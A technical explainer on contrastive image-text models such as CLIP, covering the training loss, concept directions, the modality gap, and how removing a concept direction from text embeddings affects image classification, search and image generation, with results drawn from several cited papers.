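# How robust concept representations are in shared image-text embedding spaces

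## What contrastive image-text models learn

A contrastive image-text model has two neural networks, called encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector with the same number of entries, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and released in 2021. People can use CLIP to search a photo collection by typing a phrase, or to sort pictures into categories it was not trained to recognise. Developers have also built its encoders into image generators and into chat assistants that accept pictures.

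The vectors are called embeddings. If phrases about dogs and pictures of dogs line up in the shared embedding space, a change made through words may alter how the model handles pictures. This helps a developer who wants a model to ignore some kind of image but has only a verbal description of it. It may also help someone who wants to get around the developer's work. How far such a change reaches depends on how the model represents the concept, which depends on how it learned.

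### Two encoders and one loss

The image encoder and the text encoder each output a vector of, say, 512 numbers. The model then divides each vector by its length, so every embedding lies on a sphere of radius one and only its direction carries information. The natural measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for these vectors equals the dot product. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

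Training proceeds in batches of matching pairs. With $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions there are $N^2$ possible combinations, of which $N$ are right. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the objective as the average of two terms, one for finding the caption given the picture and one for finding the picture given the caption:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}\right]$$

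Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $\tau$ is a learned temperature, which reaches 1/100 by the end of CLIP's training. This loss is usually called symmetric InfoNCE.

A made-up batch of three pairs shows how it behaves. Suppose the cosine similarities are these:

| | "a dog" | "a wolf" | "a sailing boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| picture of a dog | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
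| picture of a wolf | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| picture of a boat | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 turns the top row into 31, 25 and 12. After exponentiating and normalising, the dog picture assigns probability 0.998 to its own caption, for a loss of 0.002 (using natural logarithms). The boat picture's loss is even smaller. The wolf picture is slightly closer to the dog caption than to its own, and the low temperature magnifies that small error. Its scaled scores of 29 and 26 leave the right caption a probability of 0.047, for a loss of 3.05. The average over rows is 1.017. Over columns, the loss is 0.127 for the dog caption, 0.313 for the wolf caption and almost zero for the boat caption, for an average of 0.147. The loss for the batch is the mean of the two averages, 0.582, and nearly all of it comes from the confusion of wolves with dogs. At a temperature of 1, the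 same table would give a loss of about 1.02, close to the 1.10 expected from guessing among three captions, and the training signal for correcting that confusion would be weak.

Repeated over millions of batches, this amounts to learning a statistic. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, derive the score that would minimise the loss on a given distribution of pairs. Up to a constant it is

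$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

the logarithm of how much more often a picture and a text occur together than they would by chance. A real model can only approximate this, since its scores are bounded and its vectors have a limited number of entries. Still, the formula says a good deal about what a "concept" is to such a model. It is whatever regularity in pictures helps to predict the words that people put next to them.

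### Labelling pictures with words

A trained model can classify images without further training. To sort animal photographs, a user writes a caption for each class ("an image of a lion"), encodes the captions and photographs, and gives each photograph the label whose caption embedding is most similar to its own. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples for the task. Users often write several captions per class and average their embeddings.

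*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, with weights supplied by the text encoder. The class embeddings, each divided by $\tau$, are the rows of a matrix $W$, and the scores for a picture with normalised embedding $x$ are the entries of $Wx$. Editing the text embedding of one class therefore rewrites one row of $W$, which changes how that class is scored for every picture without altering the pictures or the image encoder.

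A picture's label depends only on how its scores compare across the rows of $W$. In the batch above, the wolf picture would be labelled "dog" because 0.29 exceeds 0.26, however low both scores look. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ would change all of a picture's scores by the same amount, so its label would not change.

### Concepts as directions

A model represents a concept as a direction if there is a vector $v$ for which the dot product $x\cdot v$, where $x$ is a picture's embedding, is reliably higher for pictures that contain the concept than for those that do not. That single number per picture is then enough to detect the concept.

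There are two common ways to find a vector for a concept, which Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, describe side by side. One can encode a phrase such as "image of a dog". Or one can collect pictures of dogs, encode them all and average the results. The phrase costs nothing and needs no data, but its embedding depends on the wording. The average needs labelled pictures and takes in whatever else they have in common, so that if most of the dogs stand on grass, some grass gets into the vector. In either case a difference is usually a better direction than the raw vector: dog pictures minus other pictures, or one phrase minus another that differs from it only in the concept. Subtraction cancels what the two sides share. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions,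 offer a further route.)

The SIMAT benchmark tests whether the difference between two text embeddings also works as a direction for image embeddings. It adds the embedding of the target text minus that of the original text to an image's embedding, then finds the image nearest to the result. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) reports a score of 36.0 for CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning on captioned images. The score rose to 42.5 with extra loss terms that bring paired embeddings closer and spread the rest out. Arithmetic across the two modalities therefore works to a degree that depends on details of the loss.

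Among these works, Crabbé and colleagues' study gives the most direct count of the concepts CLIP holds in this form. They used Broden, a dataset of 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from scenes and objects down to textures, colours and materials. They took the right singular vectors of the matrix $W$ as their directions. These are the perpendicular axes along which the classifier reads the embedding. For each axis and concept, they projected equal numbers of images with and without the concept onto the axis, and counted the concept as encoded if the projection ranked the two groups with an average precision of at least 0.9.

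CLIP's image encoders did much better than encoders trained only on labels from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. But the two kinds of encoder share many concepts. Crabbé and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with the same model after fine-tuning on ImageNet and with a purely supervised model. They found between 237 and 516 concepts that all three encoded, depending on the architecture, and only 77 to 105 that were unique to zero-shot CLIP.

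CLIP's robustness does not seem to come from the number of concepts it encodes. Robustness here means keeping most of its ImageNet accuracy on sketches, renditions, odd viewpoints and other natural variants of the same classes, rather than resisting attacks. The study compared robust models with CLIP models that another group had trained on ImageNet-Captions, a smaller set that pairs ImageNet photographs with their original titles from the web. These models are not robust and typically lose more than half of their accuracy on the variants. Yet those trained on titles, or on titles with descriptions, encoded about as many concepts as some robust models. Adding tags to the text reduced the number almost to that of a supervised network, so the number of concepts seems to depend on the kind of language in the training data. Many of the robust models, but none of the non-robust ones, had a handful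 of embedding entries with values far above the rest. This is a correlation across 39 models, and the study suggests that large and varied training data produces both these high values and robustness.

The same study found that a typical axis in a CLIP encoder represented more than ten Broden concepts at once. Averages ranged from 3 in OpenAI's ResNet-50 version to 16 in a vision transformer trained on a public set of two billion pairs. The most important axis in two of OpenAI's transformers, for instance, responded to "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Deleting such an axis to remove one concept would therefore remove others too. The exact counts are only a rough guide, because the study took the axes from the classifier rather than fitting them to the concepts. It could have missed a concept that has a clean direction of its own at an angle to all of the axes.

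### How text embeddings inherit a hierarchy from images

Embeddings also reflect how concepts are related, for example that a labrador is a dog and a dog is an animal, although the loss has no term for taxonomy. Nguyen and colleagues asked where this structure comes from, and their answer bears on why words and pictures should share directions.

The test of this structure uses WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree. The embedding of a concept $u$, such as "dog", should be closer to the embeddings of its descendants (labrador, corgi) than to those of concepts on other branches (boat, sparrow). Let $s_u$ be the cosine similarity between $u$ and its least similar descendant. The violation percentage at $u$ is the share of off-branch concepts whose similarity to $u$ is at least $s_u$. If it is zero for every concept, the embeddings fit the tree perfectly. The measurements on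 real models use a percentile instead of the minimum, so that one odd descendant can't determine the score. A control repeats the measurements with the tree shuffled.

| Image representation | Mean violations | With the tree shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.51% | 50.95% |
| Untrained CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14) | 27.88% | 56.80% |
| Trained CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14) | 2.95% | 32.93% |
| Random vectors | 76.02% | 76.33% |

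Pixels already contain a rough version of the hierarchy, presumably because labradors look more like corgis than like boats. An encoder with random weights preserves this structure without adding to it. Training removes most of the remaining violations. The control's violation rate also falls, from 56.80% to 32.93%, so part of the improvement comes from a general change in the space that has little to do with WordNet. But the trained encoder's violation rate is less than a tenth of its control's, while the untrained encoder's is about half of its control's.

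An untrained text encoder produces far more violations of the concept tree than an untrained image encoder, as expected, since nothing in the spelling of "labrador" connects it with "dog". After training, the text embeddings fit the tree well. This order probably comes from the images, since it was present in them before training and missing from the words.

The proposed mechanism is simple. People caption a photograph of a labrador as "labrador" on one occasion, as "dog" on another and as "animal" on a third. The word "dog" therefore occurs with pictures of many breeds, and the loss pulls its embedding towards all of them, which is to say towards their average. To make this precise the authors hold the image embeddings fixed and treat each text embedding as a free vector, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on its size in place of the unit-length rule. For InfoNCE with a large penalty,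 the best text embedding for concept $k$ is, to leading order,

$$a_k \approx \frac{N_k}{\lambda}\left(\bar z_k - \xi_k\,\bar z\right), \qquad \xi_k = \frac12 + \frac{N}{2MN_k},$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the mean embedding of the $N_k$ images captioned $k$, $\bar z$ is the mean of all $N$ images, and $M$ is the number of concepts. If every concept has equally many captions, $\xi_k$ equals 1, and the text embedding points from the average image to the average image of its concept. The two ways of estimating a concept vector then agree: encoding the word gives the same direction as averaging the pictures and subtracting the overall mean.

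Under assumptions about how evenly captions cover the tree and how tightly images cluster, this guarantees that the percentage of text violations at each concept is at most the percentage of violations and near-violations on the image side. The rate of text violations depends on how images are paired with captions. In synthetic tests, it rose substantially when the images were scrambled among general terms, even though every caption kept its frequency. Concepts that never appear in a caption do worst, because the model gives them all the same embedding.

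The theorem assumes that the images are fixed, which is a strong assumption because CLIP trains both encoders together, and the table shows that the image side changes a great deal during training. The theorem explains how an order that already exists in images can transfer to text, but not how joint training works or how the image side gets from 28% to 3%. With the InfoNCE loss, the proof also requires the heavy penalty, although the transfer persisted under much lighter penalties in the synthetic tests. Even so, the theorem gives a reason to expect, before any experiment on suppression, that a direction found through text will be meaningful for images.

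### The modality gap

Image embeddings and text embeddings form two separate clusters in the shared space, and a linear classifier can tell them apart almost without error. This separation is called the modality gap.

Liang and colleagues described the gap between image and text embeddings in 2022 and traced it to two causes, network initialization and the training loss. The embeddings of a deep network, even an untrained one, occupy a narrow cone, and networks with different random weights have different cones, so the gap exists before training starts. To test why training does not close it, they computed the mean image embedding and mean text embedding for 5,000 captioned images. The means were 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius 1. The researchers then moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other along the line between the means, rescaled every vector to length one, and recomputed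 the loss at each step. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest with the embeddings in their original positions. At higher temperatures, closing the gap raised the loss less, and eventually lowered it. When they trained a model that started with a gap of only 0.04, the gap grew to 0.75.

Later work attributes more of the separation between image and text embeddings to the loss. Fahim and colleagues removed the other suspected causes by using two image encoders instead of an image encoder and a text encoder, pairing identical pictures, and shifting the embeddings to overlap at the start. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' embeddings apart rose from 50%, which is chance, to 100% after training. Differences between pictures and language are therefore not necessary for a separation. The gap was small, though, with the centres of the two sets of embeddings only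 0.06 apart.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave both encoders the same initial weights and fed them differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits. The centres of the two encoders' embeddings ended 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09. CLIP's learned temperature starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01.

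Their explanation can be checked on the made-up batch. At a low temperature, the loss for a picture is roughly the similarity of the closest caption minus that of the right caption, divided by $\tau$. It is near zero for pictures that the model ranks correctly and large for the few that it gets wrong. If the model cannot correct these errors, it can still lower the loss by moving all similarities towards their common mean, which shrinks the margins of the errors. Halving every difference in the table of dogs, wolves and boats lowers the loss from 0.582 to 0.423, although no ranking changes and the wolf picture is still closest to the wrong caption. If a picture has about the same moderate similarity to every caption, including its own, the captions must form a tight cluster some distance from it, which is the gap. This may also explain why Fahim and colleagues found such a small separation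 in their experiment, since with pairs of identical pictures the model has hardly any errors that it cannot correct.

A small gap between image and text embeddings is neither necessary nor sufficient for good classification. The evidence on removing the gap is mixed, and much depends on the method. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs in several ways. A high temperature eliminated the gap but gave a zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet of only 15.5%, compared with 51.9% for the ordinary loss. Another variant swapped pictures and captions in a share of the pairs, so that some of the wrong answers for a picture were other pictures. Swapping 1% of pairs cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised accuracy to 54.0%, while swapping half cut it to 0.05 and lowered accuracy to 46.3%. The extra loss terms of Fahim and colleagues gave 43.6% in this comparison. Their own paper reports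 gains from the same idea, but in models with only 32 to 128 dimensions. At 128 dimensions, the extra terms raised ImageNet accuracy from 13% with the ordinary loss to 14% or 15%.

Researchers can also shift the finished embeddings without retraining the model. Liang and colleagues tried many shifts and kept the best for each dataset. Widening the gap raised accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 90.1% to 90.8%, and narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%. Gupta and colleagues closed the gap by translating one cloud of embeddings onto the other, and accuracy on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version, fell markedly. The findings are compatible, since a small shift in a well-chosen direction can help even if closing the gap completely does harm. The linear classifier suggests why accuracy can fall. Moving all the class embeddings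 by the same vector cannot change any label, but moving the image embeddings, or rescaling to length one afterwards, favours some classes over others.

Separately trained contrastive models arrange pictures relative to texts in much the same way. Gupta and colleagues compared models that different groups had trained on different data, including OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, Google's SigLIP and Meta's FLAVA. The coordinates of any two of these models are unrelated, but the cosine similarities between pictures and texts agree closely, and a single rotation (strictly, an orthogonal map, which may include a reflection) maps one space onto the other. Computed from pictures alone, this rotation raised the similarity between two models' embeddings of the same picture from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9, and it also aligned their text embeddings. On a dataset of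 pet breeds, 10 to 15 classes were enough to estimate the rotation. More flexible maps fitted the pictures better but the texts worse.

The fit subtracts each cloud's mean beforehand, so the rotation gives little information about the offset between the clouds, and the tests measure class recognition more than finer detail. Within those limits, the result supports a working picture of the space as two clouds with matching internal layouts, separated by a distance that depends largely on the temperature. The difference between two text embeddings can then be a usable direction for images even though no text embedding lies near an image embedding. The result also means that a concept direction estimated in one model could probably be rotated into another.

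### Where an attack can act

Suppression means any change meant to stop a concept from affecting the output. An attack may aim to defeat a suppression, or to make an ordinary model respond to the wrong concept. Suppression and attacks can each happen at three places between the raw picture or sentence and the final similarity score.

Anyone who can submit a picture or a phrase can attack the model through its input. In a typographic attack, the attacker writes a word on an object or into the image, and the model responds to the word instead of the scene. In an adversarial perturbation, an optimiser finds a change to the pixels or wording, often too small for a person to notice, that moves the embedding where the attacker wants it. Neither attack changes the model, and each affects one input at a time, although a pattern that works on many pictures can be reused.

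A developer with access to the embeddings can make a change that applies to all inputs, for example by removing the component along a concept direction from every text embedding. In a zero-shot classifier, this changes the rows of $W$ and therefore how the classifier scores all images. The encoders don't change, so anyone with access to the unedited embeddings, or to another direction that carries the same concept, still has the information.

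Changing the weights is the deepest intervention and takes the most resources. Retraining can make an encoder place unsafe pictures near harmless captions. It can also be used for unlearning, which aims to remove a class of objects while preserving the encoder's other abilities. A relearning attack, which also requires access to the weights, trains the altered model briefly on a few examples to measure how fast the concept returns. A quick return suggests that the retraining hid the concept but left most of it in place.

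## Removing a concept from text embeddings and its effect on images

The easiest way to suppress a concept in a model like CLIP is to remove its direction from the text embeddings and leave the image embeddings unchanged. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) found in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* that this alone changed how CLIP labels photographs and, to a lesser degree, what an image generator produces.

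The aim was to stop models from relying on features that should not matter. One test uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds regardless of whether the background is land or water. CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder labels 77.3% of the pictures correctly, but only 39.6% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The other test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair regardless of gender.

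### Finding the directions with prompts

Chuang and colleagues found the directions using only text. For Waterbirds, they encoded eight sentences about backgrounds, such as "This is a picture of a forest" and "This is a picture of an ocean". For CelebA, they used six phrases, such as "A photo of a man". In Waterbirds, each class caption was more similar to the prompt for the matching background. The landbird caption had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the land prompt and 0.66 with the water prompt, while the waterbird caption had similarities of 0.65 and 0.70.

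If the embeddings of the background prompts are the columns of a matrix $U$, the matrix that deletes everything they span is

$$P = I - U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top.$$

Multiplying a text embedding $t$ by $P$ removes the part of $t$ that is a linear combination of the columns and keeps the part perpendicular to all of them. For a single unit vector $u$, the formula simplifies to $Pt = t - (t\cdot u)\,u$. Researchers had already used this kind of orthogonal projection to remove gender from word embeddings.

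The weakness of this approach is that a sentence about a forest also describes a picture, so its embedding contains more than the concept of a forest. A cosine similarity of 0.75 means that at least 56% (0.75 squared) of the squared length of the landbird embedding lies in the space that the projection deletes. Much of that is presumably common to all captions and does not help distinguish the birds, but some of it may be useful.

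Chuang and colleagues therefore added a second step, which they call calibration. They wrote pairs of captions that name the same class with different backgrounds, such as a landbird in the forest and a landbird in the ocean. After a good edit, the two embeddings in each pair should coincide. Given $n$ such pairs, where $d_k$ is the difference between the two embeddings in pair $k$, they looked for the matrix $M$ that minimises

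$$\|M-P\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|Md_k\|^2.$$

The first term keeps $M$ close to the projection and the second pulls the pairs together. The solution needs no training:

$$M^*=PC,\qquad C=\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}d_k d_k^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $C$ shrinks the directions along which the pairs differ and leaves other directions unchanged. If both CelebA pairs differed by the same vector of length 0.5, then with $\lambda = 1000$, the value used for classification, $C$ would divide the component along that vector by 251, nearly deleting it. $C$ shrinks directions less if the pairs differ only slightly along them.

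### Effects on classification and search

The table gives accuracy in the worst group, followed by average accuracy, in per cent.

| Image encoder and dataset | Unedited | Projection only | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6 / 77.3 | 48.1 / 83.6 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9 / 82.3 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3 / 84.4 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 68.8 / 84.5 |
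| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 87.0 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

(Chuang and colleagues print the same pair of figures, 61.4 and 86.4, in two places. A separate table repeats them for CelebA, so the Waterbirds entry may be a copying error.)

Calibration improved worst-group accuracy in all four cases and lowered average accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA with both encoders. The best method that trains on labelled images still had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, at 83.7% and 86.9%, but it needs data that a developer may not have.

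The class names in the caption pairs were essential. When Chuang and colleagues calibrated on pairs that named only the attribute, worst-group accuracy on CelebA dropped to 52.8%, far below that of the unedited model. The general difference between "male" and "female" is apparently a poor substitute for the difference between a male and a female celebrity with blond hair, so a single all-purpose direction may not be enough to suppress a concept.

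The edit also affected image search. Chuang and colleagues searched FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age, with ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person". They scored the first 1,000 results by MaxSkew, the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share and an equal share. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, average gender skew fell from 0.206 to 0.102, which corresponds to the majority gender's share falling from 61% to 55%. With the larger ViT-L/14, gender skew barely changed (0.206 to 0.200), but race skew fell from 0.768 to 0.461. The most common race's share therefore fell from about 2.2 to 1.6 times an equal share.

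### Why an edit to text changes what happens to pictures

No pixel or image embedding changed in any of these tests. The results changed because CLIP's output depends on a picture and a text only through their inner product. For any matrix $M$, text embedding $t$ and image embedding $i$,

$$(Mt)\cdot i = t^\top M^\top i = t\cdot(M^\top i).$$

The projection $P$ is symmetric, so $P^\top = P$ and

$$(Pt)\cdot i = t\cdot(Pi).$$

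Deleting a direction from the text embedding therefore gives exactly the same score as deleting it from the image embedding. Deleting it from both also gives that score, because projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once.

Suppose a caption has the embedding $t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, an image has the embedding $i = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71)$, and the concept direction is $u = (1, 0, 0)$. The original score is the dot product of the two embeddings, $0.6\times0.5 + 0.8\times0.5 = 0.70$. Removing the concept from the caption changes its embedding to $(0, 0.8, 0)$ and lowers the score to 0.40. Removing it from the image instead changes the image embedding to $(0, 0.5, 0.71)$ and also gives a score of 0.40. In both cases, the score falls by the product of the two embeddings' components along $u$, $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. If either component were zero, neither edit would change the score.

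A label can therefore change only if the class captions have different components along $u$. The landbird and waterbird captions do, since their embeddings lean towards different backgrounds.

The calibrated matrix $PC$ is a product of two symmetric matrices, so its transpose is $CP$, which generally differs from $PC$. Multiplying the text embeddings by $PC$ therefore has the same effect on scores as multiplying the image embeddings by $CP$, which applies the projection first and the shrinking second. Every linear edit to the text embeddings has an equivalent edit to the image embeddings, but the two edits may use different matrices.

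The equality no longer holds once the edited vectors are rescaled. Editing shortens a vector, and many systems rescale it to length one before making comparisons. In the example, the edited caption has length 0.80 and the edited picture about 0.87.

| What is edited | Score without rescaling | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Caption | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Picture | 0.40 | 0.46 |
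| Both | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Whether rescaling matters depends on the task. Classification compares one picture with many captions. Rescaling the picture multiplies all of its scores by the same number, so it can't change the label, but rescaling the captions multiplies each class's score by a different number. Suppose a rival caption has no component along $u$ and scores 0.45 with the picture. The first caption wins by 0.70 to 0.45 before the edit and loses by 0.40 to 0.45 after it. If the system then rescales the captions, the first caption wins again, by 0.50 to 0.45. In image search, which compares one caption with many pictures, rescaling the pictures can reorder the results, but rescaling the caption can't.

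The equality holds only for the score. Editing the caption doesn't change the picture's embedding, which still has 0.5 in its first entry. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on image embeddings, can detect the concept as well as before. The concept is also just as available to an image-to-image search, a chat assistant that takes its input from the image encoder, and anyone who compares the picture with a caption that has not gone through $P$. Text-side suppression therefore protects only systems whose operator passes every query through $P$.

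### Classifiers that carry over between text and images

Instead of using captions as classifiers, many developers train a classifier on image embeddings and discard the text encoder. Image and text embeddings sit in separate clusters, but *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) proved that under certain conditions the separation makes no difference, so language can still affect such a classifier.

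Their theorem concerns a linear classifier $W$ trained on image embeddings $x$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx-\tilde e_c\|^2+\lambda\|W\|_F^2,$$

where $\tilde e_c$ is the label vector for class $c$ (a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere) minus its average over the data. It makes these assumptions about the geometry:

- Every picture differs from its caption's embedding $y$ by the same vector, $g = x - y$.
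- All image embeddings have the same component along $g$.
- Apart from that component, the image embeddings average to zero.

Under these assumptions, the classifier gives a picture and its caption identical outputs. The component along $g$ is the same for every picture, so it carries no information about the class. Because the labels and the rest of the embedding both average to zero, any response to $g$ only adds a constant error to the output. It also increases the penalty on the size of $W$. The best classifier therefore has $Wg = 0$, so $Wx = W(y+g) = Wy$.

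Zhang and colleagues tested how well real models fit these assumptions on COCO, a large set of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Averaged by class, the gaps had nearly the same length (0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.04) and nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the mean gap. For individual pairs, the cosine similarity was only 0.70, which means that about half of the squared length of a typical pair's gap lies outside the common direction. The first assumption therefore describes classes fairly well but single pictures only roughly. The other two assumptions held well on average.

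The assumptions give another reason to use differences between caption embeddings, rather than raw caption embeddings, as concept directions. If the gap between image and text embeddings is constant and all images have the same component along it, then all captions also share a single component along it, and subtracting one caption embedding from another cancels that component. Removing the difference direction then leaves the gap unchanged, while removing the direction of a raw caption embedding usually removes part of the gap.

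Classifiers trained on photographs also worked on captions, but less well. A linear classifier trained to detect 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 67.9 on photographs and 54.3 on captions, averaged over the objects. Subtracting each modality's mean beforehand raised the caption score to 61.7. The classifier's decisions on a photograph and its caption agreed 96.4% of the time, but a random classifier's decisions agreed 86.4% of the time because most objects are absent from most pictures.

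Transfer was weaker from text to images, the direction a developer needs when they have only a verbal description of a concept. A linear classifier trained on captions scored 66.3 on captions and 48.3 on photographs. On ImageNet, a classifier trained on template sentences like those used for zero-shot labelling reached 99.7% on held-out sentences and 49.5% on photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the sentences, which a classifier can separate without precise boundaries.

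They also trained an image classifier on Waterbirds photographs in which 95% of each kind of bird appeared on its usual background, then continued training it on sentences describing the unusual combinations. Accuracy on real pictures of waterbirds on land rose from 32.3% to 55.6%, and on landbirds over water from 65.2% to 82.7%. Accuracy on the other two groups changed by 1.5 points or less. Training on text can therefore improve a classifier built from image embeddings, provided that the developer can retrain it.

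### Deleting a text direction from image embeddings

In *CLIP-Lite*, Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) found a direction for gender in text embeddings and removed it from image embeddings. CLIP-Lite is a variant of CLIP that needs only one mismatched caption per image during training, instead of a whole batch. The researchers trained it on the 118,000 captioned images in COCO.

The gender directions are the main axes along which the embeddings of paired sentences differed. The sentences came from putting word pairs such as "boy" and "girl" into templates like "I am a [word]". Each image embedding's component along those axes was then subtracted. The test used 16,225 COCO images of men and 6,601 of women, and each group was queried with ten male and ten female sentences. The figures are average similarities for the ten best matches.

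| | Male queries, before | Male queries, after | Female queries, before | Female queries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of men | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.068 |
| Images of women | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.062 |

Removing the concept almost eliminated the effect of the query's gender. For images of men, the advantage of male over female queries fell from 0.043 to 0.001. For images of women, the advantage of female over male queries fell from 0.032 to -0.005.

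This result is weaker evidence than it appears that the edit removed gender from the image embeddings. The test queries came from the same set of sentences that defined the gender directions. If the difference between two queries lies entirely within the deleted space, their scores with any edited image embedding must be equal, whatever the embedding still encodes. Projecting the queries instead of the images would also have equalised the scores. Shrivastava and colleagues describe the edited embedding as no longer encoding the bias, but they did not train a probe on it. Images may well carry gender in directions that the sentences miss. The test does establish that deleting a direction found in text can remove an image embedding's response to that kind of text.

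### Costs found in later comparisons

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, tested Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection on four CLIP models and compared it with their own method, which edits both image and text embeddings. Their method trains a small module on labelled faces to predict the part of an embedding that reflects gender, age or race, then subtracts that part. One training loss makes the predicted parts agree across images and texts. Another makes captions that differ only in the attribute behave alike while preserving the original similarities between images and captions.

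These results are for one model, ViT-B/16, with the joint method trained on FairFace. UTKFace is another face dataset, and FACET contains photographs of whole people. Lower skew is better.

| | Unedited | Text only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender skew, FairFace | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.080 |
| Gender skew, UTKFace | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.040 |
| Age skew, FairFace | 0.657 | 0.777 | 0.608 |
| Age skew, UTKFace | 0.421 | 0.578 | 0.377 |
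| Age skew, FACET | 0.744 | 0.635 | 0.738 |
| ImageNet accuracy after the gender edit | 68.31% | 65.07% | 68.05% |

The text-only edit made skew worse in 9 of 24 comparisons across the four models, two attributes and three datasets. It also lowered ImageNet accuracy every time, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, although ImageNet's classes have little to do with gender or age. The joint method kept ImageNet accuracy within one percentage point of the original. But when it was used to remove gender from ViT-B/16, the share of Flickr captions whose photograph appeared in the top five results fell from 85.5% to 84.3%, while the text-only edit slightly raised it.

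*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports similarly uneven results. Text projection reduced gender skew on FairFace from 0.229 to 0.154 for queries with adjectives, but increased it from 0.337 to 0.374 for queries about occupations. The effect of a text edit evidently depends a good deal on how the queries are worded, so success on one set of prompts doesn't reliably predict success on another.

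The joint-debiasing study attributes the lost accuracy to treating the two modalities unequally, since its tests found different biases in CLIP's text and image embeddings. Unequal treatment can't fully explain the drop from a plain projection, because projecting both sides gives the same scores, before rescaling, as projecting one. A more likely cause is that the projection also removes some useful content, because prompts like "a photo of a man" overlap heavily with ordinary captions. The joint method can instead subtract a different vector from each embedding, and its training explicitly rewards keeping the old similarities. Agreement between the modalities does seem to matter within that method. Without the loss term that enforces it, age skew on FairFace rose from 0.608 to 0.691, above that of the unedited model.

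### Image generators need a push

Some image generators take a CLIP text embedding of the prompt as input. Chuang and colleagues tried their edit on one, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". They used the calibration matrix $C$ without the projection, because they wanted to balance the genders and races in the pictures rather than erase them. They computed $C$ from 80 professions and tested it on 20 others.

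The edit reduced gender differences much more in the embeddings than in the images. The distance between the embeddings of the male and female versions of an unseen profession's prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.16. For the images, Chuang and colleagues measured imbalance as the distance between the observed shares of each group and equal shares. Gender imbalance fell from 0.412 to 0.354, which with two genders corresponds to a change from a 79/21 split to 75/25. Human annotators' labels showed a somewhat larger improvement, from about 83/17 to about 76/24. The edit had no effect for some professions, such as carpenter, for which the generator drew no women with or without it.

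The inner-product argument gives no guarantee for image generators. A generator passes the text embedding through a large network with its own learned tendencies, and it must give any person it depicts some appearance. If the prompt contains less information about gender, the network may produce its default.

*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a more extreme form in FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, where deleting the concept barely reduced the gender skew. For ten stereotyped occupations, 93.2% of the unedited pictures showed the occupation's majority gender. Chuang and colleagues' method lowered this to 92.3%, and Lin and colleagues' own plain projection to 92.1%.

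What worked was a push in the opposite direction. For an occupation that the generator almost always draws as female, Lin and colleagues chose the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\|M-P\|^2+\lambda\|MZ_f-Z_m\|^2,$$

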